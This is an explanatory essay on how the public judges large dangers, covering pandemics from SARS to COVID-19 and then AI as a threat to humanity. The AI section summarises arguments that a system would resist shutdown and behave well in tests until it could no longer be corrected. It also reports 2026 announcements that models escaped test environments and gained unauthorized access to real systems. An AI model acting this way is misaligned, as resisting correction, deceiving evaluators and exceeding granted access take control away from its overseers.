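SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, spread from southern China to about thirty countries in 2003. It infected some 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped it that July. They were partly lucky, because SARS patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so isolating them worked well. The next virus might not spread that way. Two readings of the outbreak understated this luck. Supporters of the emerging-diseases campaign could point to a new virus, spread by air travel, that international surveillance had helped to contain. To others, 774 deaths looked like a small toll for so much alarm.

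The next warning was about H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. In 2005 a United Nations official said a pandemic might kill between 5 million and 150 million people. President George W. Bush, who had read a history of the 1918 flu that summer, asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare, but no H5N1 pandemic followed.

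The pandemic that arrived in 2009 came from a different strain, H1N1, which the press again called swine flu. Journalists immediately thought of 1976. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described the president as caught once more between neglecting his duty and giving people a vaccine they did not need. WHO declared a pandemic that June, but most cases proved mild. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* gives a worldwide death toll of 18,500, compared with 50 million for 1918.

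Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who accused WHO of dropping severity from its definition of a pandemic just before the outbreak. WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from its website in May 2009, but it replied that its formal criteria had always concerned how widely a virus spread. This was a poor defense of its communication, since most people associate the word "pandemic" with mass death. Unlike the Torino Scale for asteroids, WHO's top alert level, phase 6, did not indicate how much harm to expect. Sencer's memo had also blurred the difference between spread and severity.

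Harvey Fineberg, by then president of the Institute of Medicine, led the official review. In 2011 his committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing by WHO, but it criticized the agency for lacking a consistent measure of severity and warned that the world was not ready for a severe pandemic. The figure of 18,500 was far too low because it included only laboratory-confirmed deaths. A 2012 study estimated about 284,000, most of them among people under 65. That is still close to the toll of an ordinary flu season, so the critics were right that the pandemic was mild overall, though it killed far more people than they thought.

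American officials had studied the lessons of 1976 but still had trouble explaining the vaccine. In *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, Gerwin (2012) found that news reports, government messages and the public's view of the vaccine did not match.

WHO responded too slowly to Ebola in 2014. The aid group Doctors Without Borders warned in June that the epidemic in West Africa was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. CDC calculated that without more help, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by the following January. Thousands of health workers and soldiers then arrived, and the whole epidemic caused about 28,600 known cases and 11,300 deaths. An accurate warning can look like a false alarm after people act on it, and some people took the gap between CDC's figure and the outcome as proof of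 another exaggeration.

Doctors diagnosed only four Ebola cases in the United States, but in November 2014, 17% of Americans told Gallup that Ebola was the country's most urgent health problem, more than named cancer. Party loyalty also affected confidence in the government. In Pew surveys, Republicans trusted the government more than Democrats did to handle bird flu under President Bush, while Democrats trusted it more to handle Ebola under President Obama.

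### Prepared on paper

After 1976 officials gradually changed how they planned for pandemics. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff, in *Unprepared* (2017), calls this new approach "preparedness" and traces it to civil defense planning for nuclear war. Insurers and ordinary health agencies calculate risks from past cases, but preparedness is meant for disasters whose probability nobody can calculate. Planners imagine that the disaster has already begun, act out the response and look for what is missing. They therefore don't have to settle how likely the disaster is, a question Sencer's advisers never debated. But an exercise only identifies gaps, and filling them still requires funding.

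From January to August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which an imaginary new flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants could not agree on which agency was in charge, and they ran short of money and protective equipment. That October Johns Hopkins University and its partners staged Event 201, another exercise, in which an imaginary coronavirus killed 65 million people.

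Six days after Event 201, the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100. The average was 40.2, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared. It scored countries on 140 questions using public documents, so a government could earn points for having a plan or a laboratory network whether or not it would use them well. The total score also hid weaknesses, such as the United States ranking 175th on access to health care.

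Officials therefore knew about the danger and many of their own shortages, but they faced no steady pressure to spend money between outbreaks. Congress voted large sums after the bird flu scare and again after Ebola, then let attention lapse, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Local health departments lost about a sixth of their staff between 2008 and 2019. During the 2009 pandemic, the government distributed some 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, from the national stockpile. Ten years later, it had not replaced most of them.

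## COVID-19 and the politics of a shared danger

Nearly everyone alive has been through COVID-19, unlike a nuclear winter or a large asteroid impact. The virus appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. By the end of 2021 the pandemic had caused about 15 million more deaths than normal, according to a WHO estimate. About 1.1 million Americans had died of it by May 2023. It killed well under 1% of the people it infected, so it never threatened human survival. Still, it is the best test we have of whether experience teaches people to judge a danger of this kind. Americans drew opposite conclusions from it, largely along party lines.

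### Doubling every three days

An epidemic grows exponentially when each patient infects, on average, more than one other person. New cases then depend on how many people are already infected, so the total keeps doubling instead of rising by a fixed amount. In mid-March 2020, confirmed American cases doubled about every three days. The table starts with 1,000 cases and compares doubling with a steady increase that begins at the same pace.

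| Day | Steady increase | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 16,000 |
| 15 | 6,000 | 32,000 |

If infections double every three days, a forecast that assumes the same increase every day is right after three days but more than five times too low after fifteen. Doubling also makes hospital admissions a misleading guide to how many people are infected. If patients arrive nine days after infection, infections have doubled three more times by then, and eight times as many people are infected. A half-empty ward in March 2020 was therefore weak evidence that a city was safe.

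When cases grow exponentially, most people expect something close to a steady increase, a mistake called exponential growth bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in an online panel to estimate the national case total on each of five recent days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives made this error more than liberals did. Their guesses for the early days were higher than liberals', so they did not think the disease was rarer.

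Two further experiments tested whether a correction would help. In one, half the participants first read that many people forget how the spread of the virus speeds up, and that American cases were doubling every three days. In the other, everyone learned the current total and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days ahead, but half did so in five steps of three days. Working in steps raised the average forecast by 173%. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty in the first experiment and one time in forty in the second. As with Ingram's graphics on nuclear winter, participants gave their opinions within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

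The lesson about doubling was also incomplete. The United States had about 54,000 confirmed cases on March 24. Five doublings would have brought the total to 1.7 million by April 8, but the confirmed count was about 430,000. Testing missed many infections, and growth had slowed, partly because people were staying home. An epidemic doubles at a constant pace only while behavior stays the same, so a correct warning can look exaggerated once people act on it, as the Ebola forecast did in 2014.

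People could also support distancing without understanding exponential growth. In a German survey of young people, *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% strongly underestimated it. Yet in two of three imagined cases of someone breaking the distancing rules, more than 80% called the behavior unacceptable.

### "Flatten the curve"

Most people learned from a simple chart why they should stay home. It showed new cases over time as two humps. The tall, narrow one rose above a dashed line marking what hospitals could handle, and the low, wide one stayed beneath it. A version without the line had appeared in CDC guidance in 2007. The health analyst Drew Harris later added the line, and the chart spread around the world in March 2020 with the slogan "flatten the curve".

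The slogan "flatten the curve" was an effective frame. It defined the problem as too many patients at once, the cause as ordinary contact between people, and the remedy as staying apart. It also gave healthy young people a reason to act for the sake of others. But most versions of the chart had no numbers on either axis, so viewers could not tell how low the curve had to be or how long it would last.

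A rough calculation supplies some of what was missing. Early in the pandemic each patient infected about 2.5 others. Once enough people are immune that fewer than one of those 2.5 catches the virus, the epidemic shrinks. Without a vaccine, the share who must first be infected is at least:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

If 0.7% of about 198 million infected Americans died, a common estimate for 2020, there would be about 1.4 million deaths, even with a hospital bed for everyone. In many versions of the "flatten the curve" chart, the two humps covered similar areas, meaning that similar numbers of people were infected. Flattening the curve saved lives by preventing hospital overcrowding and by delaying infections until a vaccine was available, but the chart showed only the effect on overcrowding.

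On March 16, 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a model in which peak demand for intensive care reached eight times hospital capacity even with moderate measures. To avoid that, infections would have to be held down until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months. The same day, the White House announced "15 Days to Slow the Spread". The restrictions stayed after the 15 days ended, though hospitals in much of the country had not filled up. People who had accepted the reasoning of the "flatten the curve" chart, that slowing infections would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, could fairly ask why they still had to stay home. The chart also didn't show who would lose a job or a year of school.

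### How Americans divided

The split began with what leaders said about the virus. In late February President Donald Trump predicted that the 15 known American cases would soon be close to zero. Democratic leaders and most health officials sounded more worried. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 adults taken from March 20 to 23, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. The table shows how many percentage points more likely Democrats were than Republicans to report each precaution, and how many points more likely people earning $150,000 a year were than people earning $50,000. Both comparisons are adjusted for age, education, place and other differences.

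| Precaution | Democrats over Republicans | Higher over lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided contact with others | 17.3 | 7.8 |
| Self-quarantined | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| Avoided gatherings | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Washed hands more | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Changed travel plans | 6.3 | 14.9 |

Party affiliation mattered more than income for everything except travel. Most people in the country still took the danger seriously, since 77% said they were avoiding gatherings.

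People may give survey answers that their party would approve of, so Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, also measured where people went. They used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places from late January to mid-July. They compared a strongly Republican county, where Trump had won about 81% of the vote in 2016, with a strongly Democratic one, where he had won 41%. After they adjusted for state policies, population density, local cases and deaths, weather and the local economy, the Republican county had 11.5% more visits in the week of April 6 and 15.2% more in the week of May 11.

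Visits had fallen by 64% nationally in the first of those weeks. The gap can be expressed as a share of that whole change:

0.115 × 0.36 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 6.5%

By this measure, even the larger gap in May was only 15% of the change since January. In a survey of 2,000 adults in early April, strong Democrats said they had cut their contacts by 72.1% and strong Republicans by 67.8%. Nearly everyone was staying home that spring, some a little more than others, although news coverage of the divide gave the impression that Democrats and Republicans were behaving in opposite ways.

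Participants in the same survey predicted the number of new American cases in April. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans 174,000. Half the participants could win up to $100 for accuracy, but this did not narrow the gap, so the two groups apparently did believe different things. The actual number was roughly 880,000, so both groups underestimated it by more than ten times the difference between their predictions.

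Local experience at first seemed to confirm each side's view. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, the virus first struck Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. In rural Republican counties, people lived under restrictions for weeks while few of their neighbors fell ill. The virus later reached these counties too, and between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. Yet *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found that the partisan gap in behavior and beliefs lasted throughout the ten months to February 2021, even among people at high risk of dying.

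The economic costs were also unequal, since office workers could keep their salaries and work from home while waiters and shop owners often could not. Allcott and colleagues point out that someone who loses more by staying home, or who faces less risk from infection, can reasonably choose to distance less. In April Trump urged his followers to "liberate" Michigan and other states with Democratic governors, and protesters demanded that businesses reopen. But personal losses explain little of the party divide. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that among 6,383 adults, party predicted support for restrictions better than the loss of a job or wages did. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reported that many people who lost income decided the crisis was worse than they had expected, though this depended on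 where they got their news. The share of Republicans who thought the media were exaggerating the threat rose from 35% to 57% within three weeks in April.

By summer, whether a person wore a mask had become a sign of their political side. *Partisanship, Trumpism, and Health Behavior in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), by Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, followed the people from the March survey through six rounds of interviews over a year. The gap between the parties grew quickly over the first three rounds and then held steady into the Biden presidency. Once the researchers accounted for whom people planned to vote for and how conservative they were, support for Trump predicted behavior, but party membership no longer did.

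The word "Trumpism" in the title may overstate what the data show. Of the 775 Republicans in the sample, 706 planned to vote for Trump, so it is hard to separate the effect of the party from the effect of its leader. Gadarian and colleagues describe their results as correlational, not causal. Other evidence does favor their interpretation over the idea that conservatives simply worry less about disease. Under President Obama, Republicans were more concerned about Ebola than Democrats were. Allcott and colleagues also cite three studies in which people distanced less after being exposed, more or less by chance, to news that played down the virus.

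### Deaths by party in Ohio and Florida

Vaccines became available in December 2020, and Republicans were less likely to take them. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) examined whether death rates reflected this difference. They matched 538,159 people who died in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 with voter records from 2017. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many to expect in each later week for each party, age group and county, and counted deaths above that number as excess.

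| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

Before every adult could get a vaccine, the gap in excess deaths between Republicans and Democrats in these two states was small and could have been due to chance, so the difference in distancing had no visible effect on deaths. Once every adult could get one, excess deaths were 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The difference was concentrated in counties where few people had been vaccinated.

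The timing strongly suggests that vaccination explains the gap, but Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in health, income or insurance in ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived in 2021. Nearly all of the gap came from Ohio, and in Florida it was small and mostly not significant, so the 43% figure may not hold for the whole country.

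Brazil had a similar pattern under Jair Bolsonaro, another president who dismissed the danger. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that peaks in excess deaths were higher in towns that gave Bolsonaro more votes. The study compared towns, not individuals, so it can't show that his voters were the ones who died.

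### Canada's united front

Canadians faced the same virus in the same weeks, and their parties did not divide over it at first. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected every message that 292 members of Parliament had posted on Twitter since January and read the 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. Members of all three main national parties urged people to keep their distance, and none suggested that the danger was exaggerated.

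The Canadian public's response, like that of its leaders, differed little by party. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative share of the vote had no significant relation to how often people searched for "coronavirus". In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the disease was or how much social distancing they did, after adjusting for ideology and background. Perceptions of the threat varied somewhat with ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, people consistently on the left rated the threat at 0.87 and people consistently on the right rated it at 0.71.

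Canada shows that a new disease does not have to divide parties from the start. Conservatives there were somewhat less worried, but no leader turned that into a party position. A comparison of two countries can't prove that the leaders were the reason, because Canada also has public health insurance and a less hostile party system. The consensus also didn't last. In early 2022 truckers blockaded central Ottawa for three weeks over vaccine rules, and several prominent Conservatives supported them. Unity among leaders seems to have delayed the conflict until the burdens had accumulated and the rules had become stricter.

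### Where the experts were wrong

The health agencies made serious mistakes of their own. In February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that masks would not protect the general public but that health workers badly needed them. Many people noticed that these claims were inconsistent. On April 3 the CDC recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public. It had good reason to change its advice, because researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But officials had also been trying to protect a supply of masks that was small partly because the government had not refilled its stockpile after 2009. They could have said plainly that masks might help a little and that hospitals needed them first.

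The evidence for and against masks was thin. A trial in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults later found that promoting masks raised their use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed infections with symptoms by about 9%. That suggests a modest benefit, larger than the early dismissal of masks implied but much smaller than some later mandates implied.

Officials also expressed too much certainty about how the virus spread. In March 2020 WHO stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. People scrubbed their groceries and paid little attention to ventilation. WHO took more than a year to say clearly that the virus travels through the air indoors. In March 2021 CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that vaccinated people did not carry the virus. The agency qualified this within days, and that summer the Delta variant infected many vaccinated people. The overstatement cast doubt on the vaccines,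 which still gave strong protection against death. One modeling study estimated that they prevented nearly 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year.

The dispute over the virus's origin did a different kind of damage. In February 2020, a statement in *The Lancet* signed by 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who had organized the statement, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal did not disclose this in full until 2021. In March 2020, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that no laboratory scenario was plausible, but private messages made public later showed that some of them had seriously considered a laboratory accident. Much of the press treated an accidental leak and a deliberately built weapon as the same theory. Facebook removed posts claiming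 that the virus was man-made until May 2021.

It is still not known whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and most virologists who have published on the subject favor an animal source, but nobody has found the animal it came from. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory leak was more likely. That June, a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence favored an animal source, but that it could not rule out a leak because China had not shared the necessary data. The scientists who dismissed a leak in 2020 may turn out to be right, but they claimed to know where the virus came from when they did not.

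### Who lost trust, and when

Americans' trust in scientists fell during the first two years of the pandemic. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, published in January 2026, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. Among Republicans, the share fell 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats.

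Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) blames the fall in confidence in scientists on both the experts' errors on masks and vaccines and the way politicians and misinformation distorted policy. The two are hard to separate. Democrats heard the same wrong statements, so if errors alone had caused the fall, they should have lost confidence too. Party leaders and partisan media must therefore account for much of it. But the mask reversal these critics cited really happened. A restaurant owner who had lost a business to the rules also had more reason to care whether the advice behind them was sound.

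Some trust probably disappeared without any partisan attack. Pew Research Center found that public confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including the military and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023. In Britain, where the main parties mostly agreed on lockdowns, people view scientists less favorably than before the pandemic and are less sure of researchers' integrity, according to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026). But few people have rejected science altogether. A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries found that most trust scientists, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*.

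Trust fell most sharply later, among Democrats. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, shows that the share of Americans who trust the CDC's health recommendations stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, when the errors made during the pandemic were already well known. Then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary, and the government cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children.

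| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

Trust in the CDC changed far more in a single year because of new leadership than it had over the previous three years. Some of the change reflects party loyalty, but it is also a reasonable response to new advice that many doctors' organizations reject, so the figures can't show that Democrats blindly follow party cues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) indicates that people distinguish between an agency's staff and the politicians in charge of it.

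Opinions of vaccines have changed less. In the Harvard poll, the share of Americans who called childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026. The pandemic seems to have raised confidence only temporarily. Still, 77% say that children should have to be vaccinated to attend school, including majorities of both parties. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, likewise found in October that both Republicans and Democrats had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines. But about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. President Trump had just ordered changes of that kind, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into three.

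### A treaty waiting for its annex

Governments tried to write the lessons of the pandemic into international law. On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It states that WHO can't order lockdowns or vaccine mandates, because opponents in several countries had told people that WHO would. The agreement doesn't bind any country yet, because countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens, and sixty of them must then ratify it.

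Under the planned annex, countries that detect a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop using this material. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic products available to WHO during an emergency and donate at least half of that. Poorer countries have reason to insist on firm terms. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which was still short of vaccine.

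The United States left WHO in January 2026. In May, negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. That September, delegates had still not agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" or on the role of laboratories and genetic databases, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning about delay from a leader of the original talks. In November, member states again committed to finishing the annex, this time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

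### What people learned for the next pandemic

There is little sign that living through COVID-19 made Americans better at judging the next pandemic. They learned a lot about the disease itself, including how to test themselves at home and why ventilation matters. But the general lessons they drew depended on their politics. Some took the pandemic as a warning that the world badly needs disease surveillance and vaccines. Others took it as a warning about governments that close schools, or about laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

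People can't settle such disagreements from memory, because their memories change to fit the side they are on. In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, the psychologist Philipp Sprengholz and colleagues asked Germans to recall answers they had given earlier in the pandemic. Vaccinated people tended to remember being more worried than they had said at the time, and unvaccinated people less worried. Offering money for accurate recall did little to improve it.

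American policy since then reflects the second set of lessons more than the first. By late 2021 more than half the states had passed laws limiting the powers of health officials. In May 2025 Trump ordered tighter limits on research that could make viruses more dangerous, a step that many people who worry about pandemics had long wanted. Three months later the health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The same technology had produced the first COVID-19 vaccines in under a year.

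## How AI came to be seen as a threat to humanity

Americans disagreed about COVID-19, but they had all lived through it. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale, so people have had to judge the danger from films, insiders' warnings, reports of smaller incidents and their own use of chatbots. In polls, the share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity has ranged from about 4% to more than 70%, mostly because pollsters phrased the question differently.

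### An old plot and a newer argument

Stories about machines that turn on their makers were familiar long before anyone could build such a machine. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill nearly everyone. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984) a military network tries to exterminate humanity.

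A few scientists took the idea seriously. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine smarter than people could design an even smarter one, which could do the same. Mostly specialists discussed the subject until 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The book sold well, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

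Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only aim is to make paper clips. It doesn't hate anyone, but it would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't make paper clips, and it would try to get more metal, energy and computing power. Nearly any other aim would give a capable system the same reasons to protect itself and gather resources. If such a system were also better than people at planning and persuasion, people might be unable to correct it.

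The way developers now build AI makes it easier for a system to end up with the wrong aim. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and then judge from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. A system might score well in training for reasons that later lead it to act in ways they didn't intend.

Bostrom added that good behavior in tests might prove little, since a system that expected people to correct it would have reason to behave well until they could no longer correct it. Critics object that this makes the theory almost impossible to refute. They have a point about its strongest version, but researchers can test weaker versions by looking for systems that already break rules or deceive their supervisors.

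Popular culture thus gave AI a bridging metaphor, in Ungar's sense, decades before the public needed one. HAL, which kills the crew to protect its mission, is fairly close to Bostrom's argument, but the Terminator suggests the danger requires malice and a metal body. Someone who finds killer robots silly may reject Bostrom's argument without having heard it.

### ChatGPT and two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had talked to a machine that could write essays and code. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

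The second letter, from the Center for AI Safety that May, was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had just left Google to speak freely. The letter gave no evidence and did not explain how AI could cause extinction. It influenced people through the standing of its signatories and by grouping AI with dangers they already took seriously.

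British opinion moved quickly that year. YouGov reported that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points within a year. The share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for robots and AI rose by 20 points to 64%, about level with meteorites (62%) but well below nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%). But when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when they thought about AI. Half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

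### The resignation of September 2026

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had lost out to "shiny products". In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had argued for years that superhuman AI would be fatal, made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

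A warning event came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his charge that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

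Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research (making a system's aims match what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees were generally the most worried.

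Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same since 2023 and reached far fewer readers. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026), about 25 times Leike's total.

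Some accounts treated these views as a count of people or of supporters. Neither inference is reliable, because one person can view a post several times, and people share posts they think are absurd.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference in reach. The first is that the public was already angry at the industry, since opinion had turned against new data centers early in 2026. The second is an "availability cascade", a term from Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against what he wrote. The two explanations are compatible, but neither would have let anyone predict which post would spread widely. Sharma's post reached far fewer people, even though opinion was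 already turning against the industry by February.

Skeptics suspected marketing, because saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is powerful. Coxon denied this, telling Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but it doesn't show whether he is right or what motivated the people who stayed.

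In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do, whereas Sagan had given readers of *Parade* an address to write to.

### What an outsider can check

A reader with no technical training can check some of this. The companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and they had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. People who know the technology well have also said publicly that they are afraid of it. Both facts support the modest claim that developers don't fully control the systems they have now.

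An escape from a test environment doesn't establish that AI could cause human extinction, because it doesn't show whether a far more capable system would have lasting aims of its own, or whether people could still stop it. Outsiders also can't examine the unreleased models that worry insiders. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, not a figure based on a count of past cases. The same is true of the 0.1% in the *Stern Review*, although Hubinger, unlike Stern, meant his number as an estimate. Specialists' estimates differ enormously.

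People can at least see for themselves how fast AI is improving, but few seem to expect the improvement to continue. In spring 2026, YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks and how it would compare a decade later. The table shows the share who said AI was, or would be, better than people.

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
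| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |

Each person rated only 15 of the tasks, so the small changes in the first two rows could be due to chance. As a group, these respondents predicted almost no progress in software or research over ten years. But when the same survey asked about intelligence in general, 54% said AI had already overtaken people or was at least somewhat likely to do so eventually. Many seem to accept the idea of superhuman AI without connecting it to any particular job. The argument that AI could cause extinction relies on that connection, because a system needs specific skills, such as writing software, to escape control.

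### One fear, six questions

Pollsters have asked about AI and human survival in many ways. These six questions all went to national samples of Americans.

| What pollsters asked | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threat is most likely to cause human extinction? | 2023 | Adults | about 4% chose AI |
| Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 2023 | Voters | 76% said yes |
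| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | February 18 to March 1, 2026 | 2,177 adults | 41% concerned |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adults | 45% concerned |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% said likely |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults | 73% concerned |

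The two results from 2023, 4% and 76%, differ by more than any two from 2026 because the questions differed, not because public opinion swung by 72 points within a year. The 4% comes from a question that made people pick a single threat, so someone terrified of AI but slightly more afraid of nuclear war counted as choosing nuclear war. When the survey asked the same people how likely extinction from AI was, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty.

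People name AI only slightly more often when they can give more than one likely cause of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents name up to three. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. In another survey, Britons had to list three causes in their own words, and about 9% mentioned AI.

Answers about concern also depend on both how likely people think extinction is and how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance at 2% can truthfully call extinction unlikely and very concerning, so it is consistent for 45% to be concerned about it while 27% expect it.

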